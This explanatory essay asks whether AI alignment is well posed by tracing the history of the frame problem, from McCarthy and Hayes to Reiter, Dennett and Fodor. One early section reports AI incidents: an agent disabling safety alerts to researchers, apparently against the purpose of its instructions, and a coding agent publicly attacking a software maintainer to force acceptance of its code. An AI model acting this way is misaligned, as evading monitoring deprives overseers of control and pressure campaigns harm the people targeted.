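# Is AI alignment a well-posed problem? A test by the history of the frame problem

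## What are the two problems, and what does "well posed" mean?

The frame problem, in artificial intelligence (AI) and the philosophy of mind, is how a reasoning system can keep track of what an action changes without working through everything it doesn't change. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted machines to reason in formal logic, raised it in a 1969 paper. AI alignment is the newer problem of getting AI systems to pursue what some person or group intends or values, and it now has its own research field. Some critics say the alignment question is confused, or ill posed, and will go away once people think about it properly, as critics once said of the frame problem.

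Whether the complaint is fair to alignment depends partly on what "ill posed" means, and people use the phrase in two quite different senses.

### A robot takes a cup from a cupboard

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a robot that has to make tea and stores what it knows as a long list of sentences. They give the location of the cup, the colour of the teapot, the temperature of the room, the date, the position of the robot's arms and much else. When the robot takes the cup out of the cupboard, the sentence about the cup's location becomes false and needs replacing, while the sentences about the temperature and the teapot remain true. But if a spoon was lying in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and the list is wrong about the spoon until something corrects it.

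People deal with this sort of thing without noticing. A designer who wants a robot to do the same faces several separate difficulties, all called the "frame problem".

The representation version of the frame problem, from 1969, is how to state in logic what an action changes without listing everything it leaves alone. A rule about moving cups should imply that the teapot keeps its colour and the date stays the same, without the designer having to write a line for each.

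The inference version is the problem of computing the results of an action without checking every fact the action leaves unchanged. A robot with forty stored sentences can check them all after each movement, but a robot that knew as much as a person could hardly do so.

The relevance version, which is the philosophers' frame problem, is how a thinker finds what matters in an open-ended situation without considering everything. What matters about the cup depends on the robot's task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot. If it is cleaning the cupboard, the bare patch of shelf where the cup stood matters more. The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared the difficulty to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking.

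Much of the later argument arose because the two problems share a name. Logicians can completely answer the representation question without making any progress on the relevance question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the representation version "more-or-less solved" but describes the relevance version as a real threat to the view that the mind works mainly by inference over stored sentences.

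### An agent with orders to send no messages

People rarely spell out everything they want when they assign a task. They leave out what a sensible colleague would take for granted, and an AI system may not fill in those gaps as they would have wished.

A fairly clear example came out in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026), an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) was instructed to send no messages about its task, and it also disabled the automatic safety alerts to researchers. An alert is a kind of message, so the agent's conduct fit the wording of the instruction but not its purpose, since nothing in the task required turning the monitoring off. OpenAI has not determined whether the agent merely carried an instruction too far or had some tendency to evade monitoring. Better wording might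 fix the first problem but would do little about the second.

Other failures involve no misread wording. Anthropic (2026), another AI developer, reports that after a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an autonomous coding agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Getting code accepted is an ordinary aim, but hardly anyone who gave an agent that aim would have approved of the method.

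In September 2026 OpenAI announced a framework for tracking and disclosing what it calls "misalignment". According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* (2026), this includes models acting without authorization, coordinating with other models and evading oversight. People can use this working label to classify incidents, but not to tell when the problem has been solved. Existing precise definitions differ on whose wishes count and whether the system has to succeed or only try.

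### Why compare them

The frame problem and the alignment problem both started among people building AI systems, and both drew in philosophers who thought the engineers had found a broader problem. Daniel Dennett wrote that AI had found in the frame problem "a new, deep epistemological problem" that generations of philosophers had overlooked. Failure to answer either problem would count against a whole way of building intelligent machines, not just one product.

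In both cases, some experts doubt that there is anything to solve. The AI researcher Drew McDermott gave a 1987 essay on the frame problem the subtitle "Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and persistent critic of AI, thought the difficulty arose only for people who had already accepted a mistaken picture of the mind. With alignment, some doubters expect the difficulty to vanish as machines get better at understanding what people mean, and others think the word cannot refer to a single problem when people's values differ so much.

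The frame problem is a useful comparison for alignment because it is old. From the 1970s onwards, people claimed that it was solvable, that it was fatal to AI, or that it rested on a blunder, and we can now check how most of those claims fared. A resemblance between the two debates doesn't prove who is right in either, and a single case can't show how alignment will turn out. But the history of the frame problem can show which kinds of argument held up and which only sounded good, and so suggest some tests. Few published works compare the two problems, so most of the comparison has to start from what participants in each debate wrote about their own problem.

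### Hadamard's three conditions

"Well posed" is a term from mathematics. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea in 1902, in a paper on the equations of physics. *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (Almasy, 2009) traces how the definition developed. The 1902 version required only that a solution exist for any data and that it be unique. In 1923 Hadamard also required stability, and Richard Courant was the first to state all three requirements together.

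The modern definition, as in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Ill-posed problems*, concerns the task of finding a solution z from data u. The problem is well posed if:

1. for every u there is a solution z;
2. there is only one such z;
3. the solution is stable, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any two sets of data within δ of each other have solutions within ε of each other.

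The third condition is needed because nobody ever knows physical data exactly. If a measurement error too small to detect can change the answer completely, the problem has no answer in practice.

Hadamard had an example in which this goes spectacularly wrong. Take the Laplace equation in two dimensions, which describes (among other things) a steady temperature across a flat plate. Along the line y = 0, fix the value at (1/n)cos(nx) and the slope in the y direction at zero. Exactly one solution fits:

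u(x, y) = (1/n) cos(nx) cosh(ny)

Cosh grows roughly like an exponential. With n = 20, the data stay within 0.05 of zero, but one unit away from the line the solution reaches about 12 million. If the data were exactly zero, the solution would be zero everywhere. As n increases, the data shrink towards zero and the solution grows even larger. By contrast, a small change in a vibrating string's starting shape causes only a small change in its later motion.

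Hadamard mistakenly concluded that any problem with a basis in physical reality must be well posed, and for many years mathematicians treated ill-posed problems as curiosities. But much of science works back from effects to causes, and such problems are very often ill posed. In electrical impedance tomography, for instance, a technician passes currents through electrodes on a patient's chest and tries to reconstruct the conductivity of the tissue inside from voltages at the skin. Almasy describes this problem as highly ill posed but still reconstructs images from a volunteer's chest.

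The way round is to add information that the measurements do not contain. Under the method of the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, called regularisation, one gives up looking for the z that reproduces the data exactly and looks instead for the z that makes this sum as small as possible:

(misfit between z and the data)² + α × (penalty on z)

The penalty might measure how jagged z is, and the number α sets how much weight jaggedness gets relative to fit. An estimate of the measurement error helps in choosing α. A suitable penalty makes the answer stable. But somebody had to decide that smooth answers were more credible than jagged ones, and a different penalty can give a different picture of the same chest.

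So a proof that some version of alignment is ill posed in Hadamard's sense would be useful, and it would not make the problem hopeless. It would show that researchers' data alone cannot settle the answer and that they must state what assumptions they are adding.

### The looser sense

Outside mathematics, someone who calls a problem ill posed usually means that nobody can say what would count as an answer. This differs from failing Hadamard's conditions and is in one respect more basic, because those conditions apply only after someone has specified the possible data, the possible solutions and a way of measuring distance within each. People have agreed on none of these for alignment in general, so it can't be tested against the conditions until someone specifies them. The data might be instructions, choices or what people would want on reflection, and the solution might be a set of goals,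 a machine or an institution.

A problem can fail Hadamard's conditions even when it is clear what the right answer would be. Impedance tomography of the chest fails them, although the right image would be the one that matches the inside of the chest.

It also does not make sense to require all three conditions of every problem. An engineer does not need a unique solution to build a bridge, and it would be an advantage if many different AI systems counted as aligned. Uniqueness matters more when the task is to infer a person's values from their behaviour, since two incompatible answers may fit the same behaviour and a machine can act on only one of them at a time. Stability seems to matter in both cases, because an alignment method would be little use if a slight misstatement of the goal led to wildly different conduct.

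In the looser sense, the representation version of the frame problem is better posed than the relevance version. An answer to the representation version is a reasonably short set of formulas that imply the right conclusions about the cup, the teapot and the spoon, and a logician can check whether a proposed set does this. It is harder to say what would answer the relevance version. Perfection cannot be the standard, because people also forget the spoon. McDermott emphasized human error in defending AI. Fodor replied, in effect, that pointing to human limits does not explain how a thinker decides what to consider and what to ignore, which was the original question.

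### Four ways for a dispute to end

When people stop arguing about a problem, they may have solved it, but there are other possibilities.

A problem is solved when someone overcomes the difficulty as it was stated. The representation version of the frame problem can reasonably be called solved, since logicians now have several workable ways to write down what actions change without listing everything they leave unchanged.

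A problem is dissolved when someone shows that the difficulty depended on a false or needless assumption. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to measure the Earth's speed through the ether, the medium they believed carried light. Einstein's theory of relativity made the ether unnecessary, and without an ether there was no such speed to measure.

A problem is bypassed when systems can do the task without anyone having answered the original question. For example, chess programs beat grandmasters largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, and nobody first had to explain how a grandmaster sees at a glance which few moves are worth considering.

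People reframe a problem when they replace its question with a different one that serves the same purpose. Tikhonov did this with ill-posed problems by asking for a stable approximate solution instead of an exact one.

A bypass is easy to mistake for a solution because the machine does the job in either case, and the difference may show only when conditions change. Dreyfus made this distinction when he complained that Rodney Brooks's simple robots, which stored no description of the world, "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem. He argued that the robots responded to a few fixed features of their surroundings and could not cope with a change in what those features meant.

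The risk of reframing is that the new question may be easier because it is no longer the one that mattered. Almasy opens with a remark by the statistician John Tukey, who preferred an approximate answer to the right question, even if that question is vague, to an exact answer to the wrong one. Anyone who offers a precise substitute for alignment has to show that it still serves the purpose for which people wanted alignment.

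Different versions of the same problem can also have different outcomes. The verdict "more-or-less solved" applies to the frame problem as McCarthy and Hayes stated it in 1969. Dreyfus hoped that a better account of the mind would dissolve the relevance version, and an answer to the 1969 question would not have satisfied him.

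## What was the original frame problem, and was it solved?

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a program that keeps its knowledge as sentences of formal logic and acts once it has proved that an action will achieve its goal. They divided intelligence into a representation of the world, from which the right answer follows, and a mechanism that finds the answer, and they limited the paper to the representation. A solution to the problem they raised would therefore be a way of writing knowledge down, regardless of how quickly a machine could use it.

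### Situations, fluents and actions

Their notation is the situation calculus, in which a situation is the complete state of the world at an instant. Nobody could describe one in full, so the program works with whatever facts it has. A fluent is anything whose value can differ between situations, such as where John is or whether it is raining. The term result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in situation s. Later authors mostly leave out the person and write do(a, s) for the situation after action a.

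With these pieces one can write down what an action achieves. In simplified form, McCarthy and Hayes's rule for opening a safe with a key is:

HasRightKey(s) ∧ AtSafe(s) → SafeOpen(do(unlock, s))

That is, if someone in situation s has a key that fits the safe and is standing next to it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from unlocking it. Logicians call this kind of formula an effect axiom.

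A plan with several steps needs several such formulas, and each step has to start from the situation in which the previous step ended.

### Looking up a telephone number

McCarthy and Hayes tried the notation on a two-step plan: a person who wants to talk to someone looks up the number in the telephone book, then dials it. They wrote down assumptions that seemed to be enough: the caller has a telephone and a telephone book; the other person is listed and at home; anyone who looks up a listed number then knows it; and anyone who has a telephone and dials the number of a person at home gets into conversation with that person.

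The conclusion does not follow, because the premises place the telephone with the caller, and the other person at home, only in the initial situation. The caller dials in the next situation, and the premises don't rule out that the telephone vanished or the other person went out when the caller opened the book. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding two clauses to the rule for looking up a number: the caller still has whatever he had before, and the other person is still wherever she was. They admitted that the additions were "quite ad hoc".

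Additions like these are now called frame axioms, formulas stating that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes calculated that n actions and m fluents might require mn of them. A simple household robot might have 100 actions and 200 fluents, which makes 20,000 pairs. If each action changes two fluents on average, 200 pairs are effects and the designer has to write frame axioms for the other 19,800. Adding one more fluent, such as whether the window is open, could require another 100.

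In a draft of *The Frame Problem Today* (McCarthy, 1987), McCarthy gave a reason to think a better way must exist. People aren't conscious of knowing large numbers of facts about what actions don't change, and they don't recite such facts when they explain an action to someone else.

Frame axioms have another problem besides their number. In *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, Schubert (1990) pointed out that many of them are false when more than one person is acting. For example, the person being called may well leave the house while the caller is looking up the number.

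McCarthy and Hayes suggested two main approaches to the problem. One was to attach a group of fluents to a "frame" and describe an action by listing the fluents in the group that it changes and assuming the rest keep their values. Computer programs already work this way, since an instruction that assigns a new value to one variable leaves the others unchanged. The problem takes its name from this proposal, and McCarthy later traced the term "frame" to the co-ordinate frames of geometry. He came to think frames were too rigid for a body of common-sense knowledge that has to keep growing.

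The other suggestion was to let the program conclude that things *normally* go a certain way. McCarthy and Hayes had noticed that the telephone plan could fail because the page was missing, the caller was blind, someone had inked out the entry, or the telephone system was out of order. A designer could exclude each of these by name and still think of more. McCarthy and Hayes sketched an operator called "normally" for such cases, but warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless.

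Hayes returned to the subject in a 1973 paper, "The Frame Problem and Related Problems in Artificial Intelligence". He used a single notation to describe the methods people had proposed by then, and connected the frame problem with the problem of how a robot should adjust its beliefs when it meets evidence against them.

### Letting sleeping dogs lie

Engineers had meanwhile found a way to avoid frame axioms altogether. STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, stores the current state of the world as a list of sentences. Each action has preconditions, a list of sentences to delete, and a list of sentences to add. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the program deletes the sentence that puts the cup in the cupboard and adds one that puts it in the robot's hand. It leaves every other sentence unchanged. This is the STRIPS assumption, and McDermott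 named the general approach the "sleeping dog" strategy.

It is easy to write and takes little computation. But it works straightforwardly only when the program has complete information about the state of the world, and someone has to foresee every change that belongs on the two lists, including the movement of any spoon in the cup.

Logicians also worried that STRIPS relied on a programmer's convention, which didn't explain why the untouched sentences should still be true. In 1990, Schubert showed that leaving those sentences alone is a sound step in ordinary logic, given suitable axioms about which actions can cause which changes, although many people had assumed that the strategy lay outside ordinary logic.

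### Why ordinary logic cannot hold the rule

The 1969 paper needed a general presumption that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. Shanahan calls this the common sense law of inertia in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He illustrates it with two effect axioms, which state that painting an object gives it a new colour and that moving it gives it a new position. Suppose A is a red object in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden. But the two axioms alone imply only that A is in the garden, because they do not rule out a change of colour during the move.

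The law of inertia is hard to write down because classical logic is monotonic, which means that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. But the law of inertia has exceptions that nobody can list beforehand. If the designer has written that moving an object never changes its colour, and someone later adds that moving it into a pot of paint does, the two statements contradict each other. If the designer instead lists exceptions to the rule, the program has to prove that none of them has occurred each time it moves anything, and the list keeps growing.

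To address the frame problem, researchers built non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can make a program withdraw a conclusion. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give an everyday example. A student who usually meets his adviser on Thursdays concludes that they will meet next Thursday, then withdraws that conclusion on hearing that the adviser will be away.

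Raymond Reiter, a logician then at the University of British Columbia, included a "frame default" in his survey of defaults, *On Reasoning by Default* (1978). In 1980 he gave it a precise form, in which a program concludes that a fact holds after an action if it held before and it is consistent to suppose that it still does. This rule is circular, because what is consistent depends on what the program concludes from its other defaults. Reiter dealt with the circularity by looking for sets of conclusions, which he called extensions, that stay the same when one applies the defaults to them. Some theories have more than one extension. If Quakers are by default pacifists and Republicans are by default not pacifists, then a theory about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, has one extension in which he is a pacifist and one in which he isn't. A cautious reasoner accepts only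 what is true in both and so draws no conclusion about his pacifism.

McCarthy's method, circumscription, started from the single general axiom that a fact persists through an action unless it is abnormal with respect to that action. A model is a way the world could be that makes all the axioms true, and it is minimal if no other model has only some of its abnormalities and no new ones. The program accepts whatever holds in every minimal model. Because one axiom replaced thousands, the frame problem seemed solved, and McCarthy said that circumscription had solved it.

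### The gun that unloaded itself

Hanks and McDermott, who were at Yale, tested this on a very small story. A man is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits a while, and then shoots him. Their axioms were:

1. The man is alive in the initial situation, S0.
2. After a Load action, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the man is dead afterwards, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to the shooting.
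4. Any fact that is not abnormal with respect to an action persists through it.

S1 is the situation after loading, S2 the one after waiting and S3 the one after shooting. The axioms mention no effect of waiting, so the gun should stay loaded and the man should die.

A program that works forwards from S0, assuming as little abnormality as it can, gets this result. No axiom requires loading the gun to affect the man, so he is still alive in S1, and none requires waiting to affect the gun, so it is still loaded in S2. Axiom 3 then produces one abnormality, at the shot, and the man is dead in S3.

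But we can equally work backwards from the end. If the man's being alive is not abnormal with respect to the shooting, he survives. By axiom 3, the gun then cannot have been loaded in S2. By axiom 2, it was loaded in S1, so it must have stopped being loaded during the wait, which counts as one abnormality.

| Situation | Intended model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | alive | alive |
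| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | the man's being alive, at the shot | the gun's being loaded, at the wait |

Every model has at least one abnormality, at the shot if the gun is loaded in S2 and at the wait if it isn't. The two models in the table have one each, but at different steps, so neither is smaller than the other and both are minimal. The program can therefore conclude only what is true in both, and all it can conclude about the man's fate in S3 is that he is either alive or dead.

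Hanks and McDermott got the same pair of outcomes in both Reiter's default logic and McDermott's own non-monotonic logic, so the problem was not specific to one formalism. Their paper won a prize at the 1986 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and most later authors cite the revised version, *Nonmonotonic Logic and Temporal Projection* (1987). McCarthy (1986), who had read an earlier report of theirs, conceded that circumscription with his existing theories did not always do what he wanted, and that he didn't yet know whether to change the logic, the theories or both.

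People prefer the intended model because they expect a change to have a cause, and waiting does not cause a gun to unload. Yoav Shoham proposed a logic that postpones abnormality as long as possible, which selects the model in which the gun is still loaded when it is fired. Vladimir Lifschitz modified circumscription so that a designer could give earlier normality priority over later normality. Both methods give the right answer here. Hanks and McDermott objected that if several years passed between the loading and the shot, it would be sensible to think the gun was no longer loaded, and the preference for late changes would be wrong. They also objected that circumscription had originally been attractive as a simple method, independent of subject matter, that would pick out the sensible conclusions by itself, but now the researcher had to know those conclusions first and then construct a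 formula that produced them.

That objection was justified against the hope of a single all-purpose rule. But in 1969 McCarthy and Hayes had asked only for a shorter way to write down what actions don't change, and the objection did not show that there wasn't one.

### Listing the causes of change

Other researchers gave up on defaults and instead specified what could make a fluent change. Andrew Haas proposed this approach in 1987, and Schubert developed it under the name "explanation closure". In Schubert's example, a robot holding a box can stop holding it only by putting it down or dropping it. From one axiom to that effect, we can infer that the robot is still holding the box after it walks across the room, because walking is neither putting down nor dropping. The same axiom covers painting, talking and every other action, so the designer needs no separate formula for each.

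The saving comes from a fact about most subject matters. Few actions change any given fluent, while a great many leave it alone.

In 1991 Reiter combined these axioms with the effect axioms in one formula, the successor state axiom. For any fluent F, action a and situation s:

F(x, do(a, s)) if and only if a makes F true in s, or F(x, s) was already true and a does not make it false

A designer replaces "makes true" and "makes false" with lists of the actions that have each effect and the conditions under which they have it. Because the formula is an "if and only if", it also covers cases of no change. When an action neither makes F true nor makes it false, the formula reduces to "F holds afterwards exactly if it held before".

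For painting and moving, two axioms are needed. After action a, object x has colour c if and only if

- a is painting x with c, or
- x already had colour c and a is not painting x with some other colour.

Similarly, x is at position p after a if and only if

- a is moving x to p, or
- x was already at p and a is not moving x somewhere else.

In the same story, A again starts out red and in the house. After someone paints A blue, it is blue and no longer red, by the colour axiom. Painting isn't moving, so by the position axiom A is still in the house. Someone then moves A to the garden. By the position axiom A is now in the garden, and because moving isn't painting, it is still blue. Both conclusions follow by ordinary deduction, without frame axioms or defaults.

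The same treatment solves the Yale problem. If loading is the only action that makes the gun loaded, and none of the listed actions unloads it, then the gun is loaded after an action if and only if that action was loading or the gun was already loaded. The gun therefore stays loaded during the wait. The man is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before it and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun, so he dies when the gun is fired.

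In *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2003), Brachman and Levesque say the approach generally needs one successor state axiom for each fluent, one axiom for each action stating when it is possible, and a set of statements that differently named actions are different. The household robot with 100 actions and 200 fluents would therefore need 200 successor state axioms and 100 axioms about when actions are possible, in place of 19,800 frame axioms. Writing out the statements about names for every pair of actions would add 4,950 more, but they all follow one pattern and a program can generate them. The length of each successor state axiom depends on how many actions affect that fluent, so the total length grows roughly with the number of effects, and the saving does not come merely from packing the old frame axioms into longer formulas.

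### The completeness assumption

Reiter called his paper a simple solution "(sometimes)", and the qualification matters because the "only if" half of the axiom is correct only when the designer has listed every way the fluent can change. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) regards this as a drawback of the method, which reduces the number of axioms about what doesn't change by using "implausibly bold" ones. In real life, many things can change an object's colour, and few people could list them all.

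Over a fixed list of 100 actions, assuming that only painting changes colour commits the designer to the same claims as writing separate frame axioms for the other 99. Brachman and Levesque describe the closure axioms as frame axioms in disguise. The assumption goes further than the frame axioms when someone adds a hundred-and-first action. The old frame axioms don't cover the new action, whereas the successor state axiom already implies that it has no effect on colour. If the new action is dipping things in paint, the designer has to rewrite the successor state axiom.

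In that sense, the designer now revises the conclusions that the program was supposed to revise using non-monotonic logic.

The axiom also requires actions to have definite effects. No prior conditions determine whether a tossed coin lands heads or tails, so Brachman and Levesque note that a coin toss does not fit the axiom's form without additions to the formalism.

### Pumps, blocked actions and the cost of proof

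Three neighbouring difficulties remained, and each has its own literature.

The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions, like the movement of the spoon in the cup. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, worked with a simplified water system for a power plant. One of its general laws is that if the power supply and the pump are working normally and the pump is on, water enters a tank called the header. If someone turns on the pump, the obvious result is that water flows. But a program that only looks for minimal change can equally well conclude that the power supply or the pump breaks down, in which case the water need not flow. Much as with the unloaded gun, the program preserves one normal fact by giving up another.

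McIlraith's remedy was to read such laws in one direction, as statements of what causes the flow of water, so that a program could not use them backwards to infer a breakdown. She then gave a mechanical procedure for combining the laws with the effect axioms into successor state axioms. The procedure applies when no chain of causes forms a loop, which is why her title also includes "(Sometimes)".

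General laws can also prevent actions. In the same plant, the pump and manual filling must never be on together, so nobody can turn on the pump during manual filling, even though no one listed that as a precondition. McIlraith's procedure can extract such unlisted preconditions because they follow from laws the designer has stated. The 1969 examples of the torn page and the broken telephone system are harder. They belong to the open-ended form of the qualification problem, in which the program may have no law that implies the missing precondition.

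Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits Reiter with solving the representational side of the frame problem and shows why the inferential side, the work of deriving what stays the same, remains. In his example, a nephew mixes poisoned milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies. To prove that the drink killed her, a program has to establish that she was still alive after the mixing, by applying the successor state axiom for being alive to that action. It has to repeat this step for each fact it needs later and each intervening action. With forty facts and ten actions, that can mean 400 separate steps, almost all of which show only that a fact has not changed.

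Thielscher's answer, the fluent calculus, treats the whole state of the world as one expression that joins the facts that hold. Suppose the state consists of A's being in the house together with z, where z stands for everything else. After A moves to the garden, the state consists of A's being in the garden together with z. A single step carries over all the unchanged facts, however many there are, including unknown ones, because the program never has to examine z. The fluent calculus is therefore a logical counterpart to the sleeping dog strategy and, unlike some other systems, does not need a complete description of the starting point. Thielscher proved that for actions with definite and finitely many effects, the new axioms are essentially equivalent to Reiter's, and gave a mechanical method for producing them.

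### Closed lists and open ones

Shanahan concludes from these results, in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that the technical problem is more or less solved. He relies on more than Reiter's axiom, because a full solution has to handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and indirect effects. He judges that several methods now do so well enough for logic-based AI.

Lifschitz reaches a similar verdict by a different argument in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, where he describes the frame default as "fully exonerated". He observes that Hanks and McDermott had tested a default that minimises abnormality, not the frame default that Reiter proposed in 1980. Reiter's frame default was almost unused until 1987, when researchers found that rules in the programming language Prolog behave much like his defaults. Faster programs for working with such rules followed. By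 2001 a version of the frame default was part of the RCS Advisor, a Space Shuttle planning system that checked whether the crew could still manoeuvre the craft when several parts of its steering system had failed. Its builders preferred the default to explanation closure because flipping a switch on the Shuttle had long chains of indirect effects.

The Shuttle is a demanding test but a closed one, because engineers had designed every switch, valve and wire and could say what each was connected to. McCarthy conceded in his abstract for *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) that the frame problem is "readily solved" in systems with fixed sets of actions and fluents. It is most acute when the system must be open-ended, able to accept descriptions of new kinds of events and fluents.

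He wrote this four years before Reiter published the successor state axiom, which supports his point. The axiom answers the 1969 question as posed when the list is fixed, because the designer can state what actions change and the rest follows without being written out. When the list keeps growing, someone has to notice which old axioms each new entry has made false. Reiter's method doesn't give a machine a way to notice this for itself, and several philosophers thought the frame problem had always been about that ability.

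## Did Dennett and Fodor describe the same problem or a different one?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett brought the frame problem into philosophy in 1978 by asking how a creature with many beliefs can update them after it acts so that they stay roughly true. This question does not concern logical notation or the number of axioms a designer has to write. Fodor asked much the same thing in 1983, and AI researchers soon complained that philosophers had taken their term and used it for something else. They were largely right about the term, but that does not settle whether Dennett and Fodor had found a real problem. The two philosophers were also not describing quite the same problem.

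### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) tells a story about a robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 works out that pulling the wagon from the room will bring the battery out, and it does this before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has that fact in its memory but never infers that the bomb will come out with the battery.

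The designers' next robot, R1D1, deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. It proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes while it is proving that the wheels will make more turns than there are wheels. A third robot, R2D1, labels each implication of its plan as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to a list to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

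The robots fail for different reasons. Dennett blames R1's failure on the STRIPS assumption that an action changes only what its definition lists. R1 does not infer that the bomb will move with the wagon, so this is the ramification problem again, like the spoon in the cup. A logician can repair R1 by adding a general law that objects on a wagon move with it.

R1D1 might reach the right conclusion eventually, but it deduces consequences in no useful order, and they never run out. For example, it can deduce that the wheels will turn fewer than 1,000 times, fewer than 1,001 times, and so on. This is an extreme form of the inference version of the frame problem.

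R2D1's failure belongs to the relevance version. R2D1 has to examine an implication to find out that it doesn't matter, so labeling it irrelevant saves no time. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky on why more axioms would not help. Ordinary logic is monotonic, so axioms about relevance remove none of the useless theorems and only add statements that they are useless. To succeed, R2D1 would have to ignore most of its knowledge without examining it first, and still examine the fact about the bomb.

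### The case for the whole pudding

Dennett knew that McCarthy and Hayes had meant something narrower by "frame problem", and he apologised to them for borrowing the name. Hayes, writing to Dennett, had called the broad problem of planning in real time "the whole pudding". Dennett thought the name might belong to the broad problem, because a solution to the narrow one could push the difficulty into another part of the broad one.

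Dennett's main example was STRIPS. It frees the designer from writing frame axioms, but R1 then misses a side effect. Dennett also gives a household example. Someone makes a midnight turkey sandwich and carries the plate to the table. Under the STRIPS assumption, the turkey stays in the kitchen because nobody specified that it moves with the plate. A programmer can amend the definition of "plate" or "bring", but Dennett expected each amendment to create new problems.

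That was a reasonable worry in 1984, but later work has weakened it. McIlraith's method for indirect effects can handle the turkey example without bringing back the frame axioms. So the difficulty stopped moving around inside the logic, at least where the designer can list the relevant laws. Dennett's worry still applies where that list is open-ended.

Dennett had another argument that does not depend on STRIPS. Suppose that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, with probability 0.5 that the door will open inwards, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to find the belief about the bomb among all the others before the bomb goes off.

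Dennett concluded that the frame problem is not the problem of induction, the question of what we are entitled to believe about things we haven't observed. The philosopher James Fetzer disagreed, arguing in 1991 that the frame problem is an instance of induction because both concern which inferences about the future are justified. Hayes disputed this, and Dennett's example also seems to count against Fetzer's view, because the robot R1D1 has all the justified beliefs it needs and still fails.

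Dennett's essay also differs from the 1969 paper in dealing with how people think. The "cognitive wheel" of its title is a design that may work very well but, like a wheel, is thoroughly unbiological. Dennett suspected that McCarthy's circumscription was one. Even if a robot someday used it successfully in the ordinary world, we might still not know how a person makes a sandwich without considering whether the mayonnaise will dissolve the knife. McCarthy and Hayes had not set out to explain this, since they had limited their paper to representation.

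### Fodor's argument

Fodor came to the subject from a theory about how the mind is divided. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) argued that perception depends on specialised systems called modules. Their most important feature is encapsulation, which Samuels (2026) explains in *Modularity* as a limit on the information a system can use once it has started work. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system cannot use what the person knows about them.

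According to Fodor, the central systems, with which people decide what to believe, have no such limit. His argument against explaining them as computation goes roughly as follows:

1. Anything a thinker knows may turn out to bear on any question, given suitable other beliefs. Fodor calls this property isotropy.
2. A computation that has to finish in a reasonable time can use only part of what the thinker knows, so it needs a boundary around that part.
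3. What belongs inside the boundary depends on the thinker's other beliefs, so nobody can draw it in advance.
4. Therefore we have no account of how a computation could fix beliefs as people do.

A cup of tea that tastes odd can illustrate the first step. Roadworks at the end of the street seem unrelated to the taste, but they are relevant to a person who knows that digging can stir up sediment in the water pipes. Fodor thought scientific reasoning worked the same way, since a result in one field can count for or against a theory in a distant one.

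Fodor concluded from this that cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" on thought and the fixation of belief, and that perhaps only the modular parts of the mind were open to serious study.

The second step needs care, because a system can have access to everything and still be fast. A search engine's designers have indexed several billion pages, so it can reach any of them without examining them one at a time. Shanahan makes this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia, then explains why it does not resolve Fodor's worry. Given the words "banana" and "mandolin", the engine will find the pages that mention both, but somebody had to think of bananas and mandolins first, and Fodor found it mysterious how people do that.

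Fodor and Dennett share the relevance version of the problem, and Dennett alludes to Fodor by calling R2D1 "Hamlet-like". But Dennett was writing about an agent that has to act before a bomb goes off, while Fodor's problem concerns any change of belief, whether or not anyone is about to act. Dennett credited AI with discovering the problem and thought that several lines of research might lead to an answer, though he had none to offer. Fodor used the problem as evidence that the computational theory of the mind fails for thought in general.

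### Particles that depend on a refrigerator

In a 1987 essay, Fodor added an argument that has no counterpart in Dennett. He challenged the assumption behind most of the logicians' solutions, that an action leaves most things unchanged.

Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. When he turns it on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, and when he turns it off, they all stop being fridgeons. By that count, flicking a switch changes an enormous number of facts.

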